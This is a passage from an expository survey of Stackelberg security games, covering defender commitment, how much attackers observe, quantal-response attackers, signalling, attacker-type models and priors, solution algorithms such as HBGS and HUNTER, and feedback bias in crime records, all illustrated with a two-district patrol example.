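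Checkpoints and dog teams at Los Angeles airport meet the condition because each covers one place at a time. Air marshals do not meet it, because a marshal who flies out has to fly back. A marshal could in theory travel one leg as an ordinary passenger. But the marshal would have to commit to doing nothing during a hijacking on that leg, and the attacker would have to believe that commitment.

The paper's counterexample has four targets and one guard, who covers either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together.

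| Target | Defender's payoff if covered | If uncovered | Attacker's payoff if covered | If uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the guard covers the first pair with probability c, the attacker expects 5 − 3c from target 1 and 4 − c from target 2. These are equal at c = 1/2. The defender much prefers an attack on target 1, so it commits to c = 1/2 and gets 9.5. If the attacker cannot see the commitment, the guard's time at targets 3 and 4 is wasted, since no attacker would go there. In equilibrium the guard stays with the first pair, the attacker strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2.

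Such cases were rare in tests on random games with ten targets, with 1,000 games for each setting. With one attack and schedules of two or three targets, the best commitment failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 percent of games. The failures disappeared as the number of possible schedules grew.

### Several types or several strikes

The theorem does not cover Bayesian games. In the two-district game, the best coverage is the same whether or not the attacker can see it, for every prior except exactly 0.2, but changing the harm done by one type can make the two coverages differ. Suppose an unpoliced strike by a minor group does harm of 2 on the shopping street (district 1) and only 0.1 at the warehouses (district 2). If the group cannot see the coverage, the police weigh 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in district 1 against 1.6 in district 2, and the equilibrium coverage is still 1/3. If it can, they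 should choose x = 3/4, which sends a minor group to the warehouses, where it does almost no harm, and reduces their expected loss from 1.33 to 1.25. The two defences differ even though the condition on resources holds, since the patrol car still covers one district at a time.

The gap can be much larger when the attacker strikes several targets at once. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* gives another example, in which the defender has one guard for three targets and the attacker strikes two. If target 1 is struck, the defender loses 11 if it is uncovered and 10 if it is covered. If either of the others is struck, the defender loses 3 if it is uncovered and nothing if it is covered. The attacker gains most from target 1 when all three are unguarded.

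If the attacker is watching, the guard should spend two thirds of the time at target 1. This makes the attacker willing to strike the other two targets, and the defender loses 5. If the attacker isn't watching, guarding target 1 doesn't deter the attacker and reduces the loss from a strike there by only 1. The guard therefore alternates between the other two, and the defender loses 12.5.

In this example, a defender who does not know whether the attacker will see the defence before striking should plan as if it will. If the attacker never looks and follows its equilibrium plan, this choice raises the loss from 12.5 to 12.8. Planning for an attacker who does not look raises the loss from 5 to 12.5 if the attacker does. The two defences also often differed in the random games with two or three strikes.

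Both results assume that coverage makes a target less attractive. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott describe an exception in *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game*. If a successful strike would destroy a target that the attacker hopes to hit again later, coverage can make striking now more attractive, because the target is more likely to survive.

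A defender can also assign a probability to the attacker having seen the defence. If the same defence is best whether or not the attacker has seen it, it remains an equilibrium choice at any probability. In the two-district game with the original losses, police who think there is a 50 percent chance that the group is watching should still choose x = 1/3, and expect to lose about 1.02. If the best defence differs between the two cases, the best choice under uncertainty may be neither of them. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011), in *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, study how to compute the best choice.

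### How much attackers see

There is good evidence that some terrorists study defences. The 9/11 Commission, quoted by Zhuang and Bier, concluded that terrorists "analyze defenses" and "plan accordingly". *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* cites research showing that terrorists plan attacks with some sophistication, and a terrorist manual stating that much of the information they use comes from public sources. Even without any organisation, drunk drivers in Rajasthan seem to have learned where fixed checkpoints stood.

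But *The Mysteries of Security Games* notes that many attackers do little surveillance, and that others attempt it but fail, for instance because the police are in plain clothes. None of this evidence measures how well attackers estimate the odds of meeting a patrol. It is easier to notice that a checkpoint never moves, or that a building has a fence, than to tell a coverage probability of 0.4 from one of 0.3.

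The two-district game shows roughly how long a group would need to watch. At x = 0.4, a major group should strike district 2, but it will choose district 1 if its lookout sees the car there on fewer than a third of nights.

| Nights watched | Chance that a major group picks the wrong district |
|---|---|
| 5 | 34% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 18% |
| 100 | 9% |

A group that watches for a few weeks therefore falls somewhere between the two views. Economists have debated whether commitment helps a leader when the follower observes it imperfectly. Kyle Bagwell questioned its value in 1995 for a leader who commits to a single action, but later work found that a leader who randomises keeps the advantage.

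Watching also takes time and may attract attention, and the group may gain little from it. At x = 1/3, a major group expects 2/3 in either district, so it gains nothing by knowing the coverage. The police benefit from the group knowing, because they lose less if it goes to district 2. If surveillance is slow or risky, the police may have to publish the coverage or make it easy to see.

The police should still hide where the car is each night. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) points out that an attacker approaching a target may see whether it is protected, or may have help from an insider. If the group learns the car's position on one night in ten, the police's expected loss at x = 1/3 rises from 0.93 to 1.06, because on those nights both types go wherever the car is not.

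### Experiments with people in the attacker's place

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) reports the largest test of limited observation covered here. In it, 218 people played 2,960 games in which three pirates guarded eight doors, modelled on the eight terminals at Los Angeles airport. Each player tried to steal treasure from an unguarded door. The players in the main experiments were engineering students, who started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents a point.

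Before choosing a door, players either observed the pirates' positions for 0, 5 or 20 rounds or were told the exact probability of a guard at each door. Forty people played each combination of defence, payoffs and amount of observation. The researchers compared DOBSS, the program in use at the airport, with simpler defences and with a new program called COBRA. COBRA assumes that attackers combine their observations with a belief that every door is equally guarded. It also allows for the attacker choosing any door that is nearly as good for them as the best one.

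Under one set of payoffs, DOBSS predicted that players would choose a particular door. Only 20 percent did so with no observations, 7.5 percent after 5, 17.5 percent after 20, and 12.5 percent when they knew the exact odds. Random choice among eight doors would also give 12.5 percent. The best commitment often leaves several targets almost equally attractive to the attacker, so a player could pick another door and lose almost nothing. But the defender's average score was −2.19 instead of the 0.39 that DOBSS predicted. With one version of COBRA, it was −0.33.

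The researchers had chosen the payoffs to make such departures damaging for the defender. With a third set of payoffs, where departures did less damage, DOBSS beat all the other defences when players knew the odds. A differently tuned COBRA later did slightly better, scoring −1.35 to DOBSS's −1.5. When the two sides' payoffs were exactly opposed, planning for imprecise choices made no difference, because any mistake by the attacker helps the defender.

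Players who had seen nothing behaved as if the guards were spread evenly. If criminals do the same in the two-district game, a minor group strikes district 1 and a major one strikes district 2. The police could then keep the car in district 2 every night and lose only 0.6. Such a group fits neither of the first two views, because it neither sees the defence nor works out the equilibrium.

Students playing for small sums are a weak guide to how organised criminals behave, since criminals can choose how long to watch and have more to lose. Each player also chose only one door per game. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* argues that existing models of human attackers leave out how attackers adapt after a success or failure.

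### Attackers who almost best-respond

Ties matter so much in these experiments because the usual Stackelberg calculation assumes that the attacker breaks them in the defender's favour. Bulinski and colleagues show that when payoffs are drawn at random from a wide range, the loss from an unfavourable tie is unlikely to be negligible. Games with exactly opposed payoffs are an exception, since targets equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

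A common model of imprecise attackers is quantal response. The probability that the attacker strikes target j is proportional to

exp(λ × U_j)

where U_j is its expected payoff there. If λ is zero the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches an exact best response. However large λ is, an attacker who is exactly indifferent between two targets strikes each equally often.

In the two-district game with x = 1/3 and λ = 10, a minor group almost always strikes district 1, but a major one splits its strikes evenly. The police lose 1.2, which is more than they would lose by tossing a coin each night. The best coverage against this group is about 0.41, with a loss of 1.04. The table compares four coverages against different kinds of group:

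| Coverage of district 1 | Sees it and responds exactly | Sees it and responds with λ = 10 | Cannot see it and follows its equilibrium plan | Cannot see it and assumes even coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

A coverage of 0.4 is at most 0.07 worse than a coverage of 1/3, and it is 0.16 better if the group is slightly imprecise. Police who are unsure how carefully the group watches or calculates could reasonably choose 0.4.

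Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, find the same problem in simulated computer networks protected by decoys. In their main game, with 16 machines, the Stackelberg defence leaves five machines equally attractive to the attacker. The defender's predicted payoff is −76.92, but it falls to about −77.4 against a quantal attacker. A defence designed for quantal response did better in all 144 comparisons across four games, even when it assumed the wrong λ.

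The advantage in the main game was only 0.03 to 0.49 points, or well under 1 percent. The paper's headline gains of 46 to 175 percent come from a separate set of tests with rebuilt payoffs. However, ties can lower the defender's score substantially. When the researchers used an older scoring system for software flaws, the Stackelberg defence had a predicted score of −63.1 but scored about −80. The quantal defence scored 0.12 to 0.24 points less than the Stackelberg defence against attackers who usually or always made the exact choice assumed in the Stackelberg calculation.

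### Secrecy, bluffing and signals

Bier and colleagues argue for making defences public on the assumption that the attacker will respond by choosing another target or not attacking. Zhuang and Bier also let the attacker choose how much effort to put into an attack. More visible protection can then discourage the attacker by making an attack less profitable, or lead it to try harder to compensate. The defender needs to know which is more likely before advertising its defences. Zhuang and Bier returned to the reasons for secrecy and deception in a 2010 paper.

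In the two-district game, the police could bluff by parking empty marked cars on the shopping street, so that the group thinks coverage there is above 3/4, while keeping the real patrol at the warehouses. If the group believes the bluff, both types go to the warehouses and the police lose nothing. If the group sees through it, both types strike the shopping street and the police lose 2.2. The bluff therefore has to work on more than 58 percent of nights to beat an honest commitment to 1/3. That success rate may be possible for a single event, but seems unlikely to last against a group that keeps watching. Bluffing could also make the police's genuine announcements less credible.

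Police can reveal something about tonight's patrol without lying. *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Xu, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) studies a leader who commits both to a randomised action and to a rule for sending signals about the result. In its example, a firm has one research team, and a start-up will enter one of two markets. The start-up prefers product 1 with probability 0.55 and otherwise prefers product 2. A product-1 start-up stays out if the team is working on product 1 with probability at least 2/3, and a product-2 start-up stays out if the team is working on product 2 with probability at least 1/2. These thresholds add up to more than 1, so without signals the firm can keep out only one type. It does best by keeping out product-1 start-ups, which succeeds 55 percent of the time.

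With signals, the firm assigns the team by a fair coin toss. It sends no signal to a product-2 start-up, because the coin toss is enough to keep that type out. It warns a product-1 start-up whenever the team is on product 1, and half the time when the team is on product 2. A product-1 start-up therefore receives a warning with probability 3/4, and the team is on product 1 in two-thirds of those cases, which is just enough to keep the start-up out. The firm now succeeds 0.55 × 3/4 + 0.45 = 86 percent of the time. The paper gives 87.5 percent, which would be correct if the types were equally likely.

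The firm has to know which type it is signalling to. If it must rely on the start-up to report its own type, a more complicated rule that gives the start-up a reason to be honest still succeeds about 78 percent of the time. Signalling brings no benefit if every type receives the same signal or if the two sides' payoffs are exactly opposed. One practical case is a railway trying to deter people from travelling without a ticket. A traveller's type is the station they start from, and each station can make its own announcement.

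Signals would not help the police in the two-district game, even if the police could send a separate signal to each type of attacker. At x = 1/3, any information about where the patrol car is tonight either leaves an attacker's choice unchanged or helps the attacker avoid the patrol.

### Finding out whether a group is watching

Police can use their own records to check for leaks. If the car covers district 1 on 40 percent of nights and the group doesn't know which nights, about 12 of every 30 strikes there should meet it. The chance of four or fewer meetings in 30 strikes would be below 1 in 500, so a count that low would suggest that the group sees the car coming or has an informant. The police would need to count abandoned attempts as well as completed crimes.

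Police could test whether groups know the coverage by changing it without an announcement and seeing whether the strikes move. Suppose that many groups pass through the city, 40 percent of them major, and that coverage of district 1 falls from 0.4 to 0.25. If the groups are watching closely, the share of strikes in district 1 should rise from 60 to 100 percent. If they are not watching and follow the equilibrium, it should stay near 72 percent. The delay before any change would show how long the groups need to watch. Against watchful groups, the police lose 1.65 a night at the lower coverage instead of 1.0. They could limit this extra loss by running the test in a few randomly chosen areas, much as the Rajasthan researchers did with checkpoints.

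Seized phones and notebooks are more direct evidence. A list of patrol times shows that a group was tracking patrols, and the number of nights recorded shows how accurately the group could have estimated the patrol pattern. Photographs of fences and cameras show only that the group studied the fixed defences.

Police should ask these questions separately about each type, because a well-funded network may keep lookouts even if a few opportunistic thieves don't. In the two-district game, when coverage is near 1/3, it matters only whether the major group watches the patrols, because a minor group strikes the shopping street whether it has seen them or only worked out the equilibrium.

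## How many types are enough, and what does a wrong prior cost?

With only two types, the police can ask detailed questions about each, such as whether it watches patrols. Real criminals vary much more, so a model with only a few types may misdescribe the groups that the police will meet. With hundreds of types, the analyst may be unable to compute a defence or find evidence for all the probabilities. This trade-off affects all four views, but researchers have measured it mostly for a defender who commits first.

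### A continuous range of attackers

In the game with one patrol and two districts, the best commitment rose from x = 1/3 to x = 0.4 when a major group's gain in district 2 could take three values instead of only the value 2. Now suppose that the gain, v, is uniformly distributed between 1 and 3, and that the prior probability of "major" is still 0.4.

A major group strikes district 2 if vx is greater than 1 − x. At x = 1/3 this is true only if v is above 2, so half of major groups strike district 1 instead. The police lose 1.2 on average, not the 0.93 they expected, and would have done better to toss a coin each night and lose 1.1. For coverages between 1/4 and 1/2, the share of major groups that strike district 2 is 2 − 1/(2x), and the expected loss works out as

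−2.6 + 4.2x + 0.8/x

This is lowest at x = 0.44, where the police lose 1.07.

With fifty districts there is no such formula, so analysts use sampling. They draw values at random from the distribution, treat each draw as a type, give all the types equal probability, and solve the resulting finite game. The more draws they make, the closer the finite game comes to the original one. With only a few draws, the results can be poor:

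| How the police model a major group's gain | Coverage of district 1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One type, with the average gain of 2 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| One random draw | varies | 1.26 |
| Two random draws | varies | 1.16 |
| Three random draws | varies | 1.12 |
| Three chosen types, with gains of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| The whole range | 0.44 | 1.07 |
| No model, equal coverage | 0.50 | 1.10 |

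When the police plan against a sample of up to three randomly drawn groups, they choose the lowest coverage of district 1 that sends every group in the sample to district 2. But some real groups gain less from district 2 than any group in the sample, and they strike district 1. Three well-chosen types do nearly as well as the whole range, so the number of types matters less than whether they include the groups most likely to change target.

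*Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe, 2011) reports similar results in larger games. The defender had one guard for five targets and knew only a distribution for each of the attacker's payoffs. Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe created 100 random games for each level of uncertainty, computed a defence by several methods, and scored each defence against 100,000 sampled attackers.

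Treating the attacker as a single type with average payoffs did extremely poorly, often worse than guarding every target equally. This is probably because such a defence makes several targets almost equally attractive to the average attacker, so attackers whose payoffs differ slightly choose targets the defender did not plan for. An exact method with a few sampled types did somewhat better, but it slowed so much as types were added that the researchers could use at most seven.

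Methods that solve the game only approximately but can use thousands of types did much better. The best of them, Greedy Monte Carlo, starts with no coverage and repeatedly adds a little to the target where it raises the defender's payoff most. For each sampled attacker, it tracks the best and second-best targets, so it can quickly calculate how much extra coverage would make that attacker switch. It used up to 10,000 types and produced the best defence in more than 90 percent of the small games.

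Kiekintveld and colleagues tested Greedy Monte Carlo on games with a few known types, where they could also compute the exact answer, and a slightly modified version of the algorithm came very close to it. A defender with limited computing time therefore seems better off solving a rich model approximately than a crude one exactly.

One of the successful methods used only a single type. It took the average payoffs but assumed that the attacker might choose any target within a margin of the attacker's best one, and it prepared for the choice that would be worst for the defender. In the small games, it did almost as well as the methods with thousands of types. The margin was hard to choose because its best value depended on how uncertain the payoffs were, and a bad choice gave a much worse defence. In games with up to 100 targets, Greedy Monte Carlo was clearly better.

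### Searching through plans without solving them all

Exact methods have also improved. With ten attacker types and five targets, solving a separate linear program for each of the attacker's plans would require 9,765,625 linear programs. DOBSS could handle games of about that size, but not much larger ones.

*Quality-bounded Solutions for Finite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Jain, Kiekintveld and Tambe, 2011) presents HBGS, a program designed to skip most of the list of plans. HBGS arranges the plans as a tree. Each level assigns a target to one attacker type, so each path from top to bottom is a complete plan. HBGS then searches the tree using branch and bound, a standard method that discards a branch once it can show that nothing in it beats the best solution found so far.

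HBGS gets its bounds from smaller games. It first solves the game against each type alone and records, for each target, the best result the defender could get if that type attacked it. The average of these results, weighted by the prior, is an upper bound on how well any plan could do. The bound is optimistic because it lets the defender use a different defence against each type.

In the two-district game, a lone minor group costs the police at least 1/4 if it strikes district 1 and at least 3/4 if it strikes district 2. For a lone major group, the minimum losses are 8/3 and 4/3. The four plans therefore have these bounds:

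| If minor, strike | If major, strike | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| District 1 | District 2 | 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 4/3 = 0.68 |
| District 2 | District 2 | 0.6 × 3/4 + 0.4 × 4/3 = 0.98 |
| District 1 | District 1 | 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 8/3 = 1.22 |
| District 2 | District 1 | 0.6 × 3/4 + 0.4 × 8/3 = 1.52 |

The algorithm starts with the most promising plan, in the first row, and computes its actual loss as 0.93. Every other plan has a loss of at least 0.98, so the algorithm stops after solving one linear program instead of four.

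HBGS also discards any target that a type would never choose, whatever the defence. With five types and ten targets, removing two targets for each type reduces the number of plans from 100,000 to 32,768. The program applies both ideas repeatedly, solving games with one type, then combining these into games with two types, and so on up to the full game.

A year later, Yin and Tambe (2012), in *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty*, introduced HUNTER, which computes tighter bounds. It solves a relaxation, an easier version of the problem in which a type may split itself between several responses instead of choosing one. This gives the defender more freedom, so the result is never worse than the true optimum. Unlike the bounds in HBGS, the relaxation also partly accounts for the fact that all types face the same coverage.

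Yin and Tambe's example has two targets and two attacker types, with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16. Under the relaxation, the defender can get at most 0.560, and the resulting defence yields 0.506. HUNTER then branches on which target the second type attacks. If it attacks target 1, the defender can get at most 0.5, so HUNTER discards that branch. If it attacks target 2, the limit is 0.506, no better than the defence already found, so the search ends without fixing a target for the first type.

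The table compares average times on randomly generated games:

| Program | Types | Actions per player | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | 6 | 30 | 3.5 hours |
| HBGS | 6 | 30 | 4 minutes |
| HBGS | 50 | 5 | 55 minutes |
| HUNTER | 50 | 5 | 18 seconds |
| HUNTER | 200 | 5 | 19 minutes |

The figures for HBGS come from its own developers. When Yin and Tambe ran HBGS with different optimisation software, it failed to solve games with 50 types within an hour. For 200 types, HUNTER examined about 5,300 points in a tree with 6 × 10¹³⁹ complete plans.

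Accepting a slightly worse defence saves more time. With 100 types, HUNTER took 178 seconds to find the best defence, which scored about 60 on average. It took less than 30 seconds to find one guaranteed to be within 5 points of the best score.

#### Many types or many targets

These programs handle many types only when each side has few actions. The possible defences divide into regions within which no type changes target. A defender with few actions has an easier problem in general, because extra types do not add many regions. Personnat and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of defender actions, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of types, and they give a method for finding every region by moving from each one to its neighbours.

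More recent work on exact methods has focused on defenders with many options. Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-and-price with novel cuts, and a new Stackelberg Security Game*, study a defender with a fixed budget whose targets cost different amounts to protect. Their program starts with a small set of allocations and adds others only if they could improve the defence. It also uses a tighter relaxation. *A study of general and security Stackelberg game formulations* had ranked earlier methods by how tight their relaxations were.

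They tested games with 20 to 40 targets but only two, four or six types. Their program solved 98 percent of these within an hour, compared with about 90 percent for the previous formulation. On the games it solved, it took less than a fifth of the time. The version published in 2025, *Novel valid inequalities and branch-and-price for Stackelberg security games*, reports a similar improvement. But six types are fewer than HUNTER could handle in 2012, and far fewer than the million that twenty districts with two levels of severity each would produce.

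For larger games, defenders still depend on approximation. *Augmented Decision Spaces for Stackelberg Security Games* (Żychowski, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters a set of candidate defences and keeps the better ones. Its results were close to those of exact methods on three kinds of test game, and it still worked on games too large for the exact methods.

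#### When more samples stop helping

Because HUNTER is fast, Yin and Tambe could also test how much a defender gains from sampling more types. In their games, the guards carry out the plan imperfectly and the attacker misjudges the coverage, each with errors of up to ten percentage points. They solved 30 games with 20 samples and then with 100, and scored each defence on 10,000 new samples.

With 20 samples, HUNTER beat one existing robust method in 27 games and another in 24. With 100 samples, it beat both in every game, but its average lead rose only from about 0.65 points to 0.85, in games where the average score was about −5. The first few dozen samples therefore gave most of the benefit. These games had only five targets, and the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of quantities the defender must choose.

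### The cost of a wrong prior

A defender with the right list of types may still give them the wrong probabilities. Suppose the police commit first in the original two-district game, and let p be the true probability that a group is major. If they choose x = 1/3, their expected loss is 2/3 + 2p/3. If they choose x = 3/4, it is 1/4 + 11p/4. The two are equal at p = 0.2, so police who believe that p is on the wrong side of 0.2 lose an extra

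(25/12) × |p − 0.2|

each night. If they are on the right side, they lose nothing extra, however wrong they are.

| True probability of "major" | Police's belief | Coverage chosen | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 3/4 | 0.417 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.208 |
| 0.21 | 0.19 | 3/4 | 0.021 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0 |

An error in the police's estimate matters only if it puts them on the wrong side of the switching point, and the extra loss then depends on how far the true share of major groups is from that point. Believing that major groups are rare when they are common is the more harmful mistake.

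Police can use this to decide how much effort to put into estimating the prior. If they are sure p is above 0.25, a better estimate would not change the patrol, so they don't need one. If they think 0.1 and 0.4 are equally likely to be the true value, they should plan for the average, 0.25, and choose x = 1/3. Finding out which value is right would then save them 0.208 half the time, or about 0.10 a night on average.

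A richer model of the types can also make the prior less important. When a major group's gain in district 2 ranges from 1 to 3 and the true value of p is 0.4, police who believe that p is 0.3 choose a coverage of 0.455 instead of 0.436, which raises their loss by only 0.003. Coverage still jumps when the prior falls below 0.2, but changes gradually above that point.

Hausken (2014), in *Choosing what to protect when attacker resources and asset valuations are uncertain*, models an attacker who strikes one of two assets. The defender spends most against an attacker with moderate resources and less against a weaker or stronger one. A defender who overestimates an attacker's strength may therefore spend too little on protection.

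### Where the probabilities come from

*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) lists two sources for a prior, the defender's own beliefs and a population of past attackers. Police and security agencies usually need both.

#### Asking experts

Wang and Bier use probabilistic inversion to infer an attacker's preferences from experts' rankings of targets. The analyst starts with a wide range of weights that an attacker might give to features such as a city's population. Each set of weights implies a ranking of the targets. The analyst then adjusts the probabilities of these sets until the implied rankings match the experts' rankings. The resulting distribution over the attacker's preferences can serve as a continuous prior.

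They also include an "unobserved attribute", which stands for anything that matters to the attacker but is missing from the model. If its weight is large, the listed features do not explain the expert's ranking well. In a case study of ten US urban areas, the weight was 40 percent for one expert when the model included only population and expected property losses. Adding air departures and bridge traffic reduced it to 18 percent. For a second expert, the weight fell only from 31 to 24 percent.

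This is a useful check on whether a type leaves out something important. But both experts were hypothetical, so the study does not test whether real analysts can predict what attackers want. Rankings of targets also do not show how common each type is.

#### Using intelligence files

Police could estimate how common major groups are by counting the groups in their files, but some groups are easier to find than others. Suppose that 10 percent of groups are major, and that detectives identify 60 percent of major groups but only 20 percent of minor ones. Major groups then make up 25 percent of the files. Police who used that figure instead of 10 percent would switch from x = 3/4 to x = 1/3 and lose 0.208 a night. They can correct for the difference if they have a rough idea of the two detection rates.

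#### Using crime records

Crime records cover many more events, but they partly reflect where the police look, as Thaler's estimates for Rochester suggested. Drug offences show this especially clearly because they rarely have a victim who calls the police. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Drug use seemed fairly widespread across the city, while arrests were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods. When they fed the police records into a published crime-prediction algorithm, it directed patrols back to those neighbourhoods.

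The two-district game shows how such records can sustain a mistaken belief. Suppose that 40 percent of groups are major, but the police start with x = 3/4 and count only the groups that their patrol meets. Out of 100 groups, the 60 minor ones strike district 1, where the patrol meets 45 of them, and the 40 major ones strike district 2, where it meets 10. Only 18 percent of the recorded groups are major, so the police keep x = 3/4 and continue to lose an extra 0.417 a night.

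If the police had started with x = 1/3, the patrol would have met 20 minor groups and about 27 major ones, and the records would have supported that choice instead. Whenever the true share is between about 0.11 and 0.43, the police's encounters seem to confirm whichever of the two defences they start with.

Danielle Ensign and colleagues proved a related result in 2018. In their model, police choose between two areas in proportion to the crime they have recorded in each, and add to the record only what they find on patrol. If one area has even slightly more crime than the other, it eventually receives almost all the patrols. Reports from residents weaken this feedback but do not necessarily remove it.

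Developers of crime-prediction software reply that their programs mostly use crimes reported by victims, such as burglary and car theft, not drug arrests. This is a fair objection to treating the Oakland study as typical, although reporting rates also vary between neighbourhoods and types of crime. In 2018 Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler published results from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. The share of arrests from each racial or ethnic group did not differ significantly between days when officers followed an algorithm and days when they followed human analysts. Brantingham and Mohler had helped found the company that sold the algorithm. The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts, but both relied on police records, so they could have shared a bias.

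Police who randomise their patrols know each district's coverage, the probability that a patrol was there, so they can correct their records by dividing the number of groups met in a district by its coverage. In the example with x = 3/4, this gives 45/0.75 = 60 minor groups and 10/0.25 = 40 major ones, which are the true numbers. Ensign and colleagues propose a correction based on the same principle. Such corrections require some coverage in every district, and the estimates are unreliable where coverage is very low. If officers notice some kinds of crime more easily than others, the police also have to allow for that.

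### Testing a type model

A defence that is optimal for the types in a model can still do badly against real attackers, so the police should test it against types that the analyst did not use to compute it. Kiekintveld and colleagues did this with large new samples, as did Yin and Tambe. Equal coverage is a useful minimum standard. If a defence based on a few types cannot beat it across a plausible range of attackers, the model needs better types.

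The analyst can then double the number of types, solve the game again, and check whether the new defence does noticeably better on the large sample. A change in coverage alone does not show that the first model was too small, since two very different defences may be almost equally good.

Leaving a type out of the model also adds a limited loss, at most the type's probability multiplied by the difference between the largest and smallest losses it could cause. Suppose one group in a thousand wants the same things as a minor group but does 20 times the harm. The police would lose between 5 and 20 a night to this group, depending on the coverage, so ignoring it adds at most 0.015 to their average loss. A rare type may still belong in the model if it could cause a disaster.

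To check the prior, the analyst should find the probabilities at which the best defence changes and compare them with the range that the evidence allows. If the range includes none of them, the prior is accurate enough. If it includes one or more, the analyst can use the formula for the extra loss to calculate how much harm a wrong prior could do.

The police need to compare the model's predictions with actual strikes to find out whether it is wrong about what real groups want, because none of these calculations can reveal that. At x = 0.4, the model with two types predicts that no major group will strike district 1. If the gain in district 2 really varies from 1 to 3, a quarter of major groups will strike it. The chance that none of 20 major groups strikes district 1 would be 0.3 percent, so 20 strikes by groups known to be major should be enough to distinguish the two models.

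Major groups might also strike district 1 by mistake. The police could check this by raising coverage to 1/2, at which every major group in the range should prefer district 2. If major groups then stop striking district 1, varied preferences are the better explanation. If they continue, they are probably making mistakes or want something that the model has left out. If detectives cannot identify who was behind each strike, the police can observe only a fall in district 1's share of all strikes from 70 to 60 percent, and they would need about 350 strikes at each coverage to detect it reliably.
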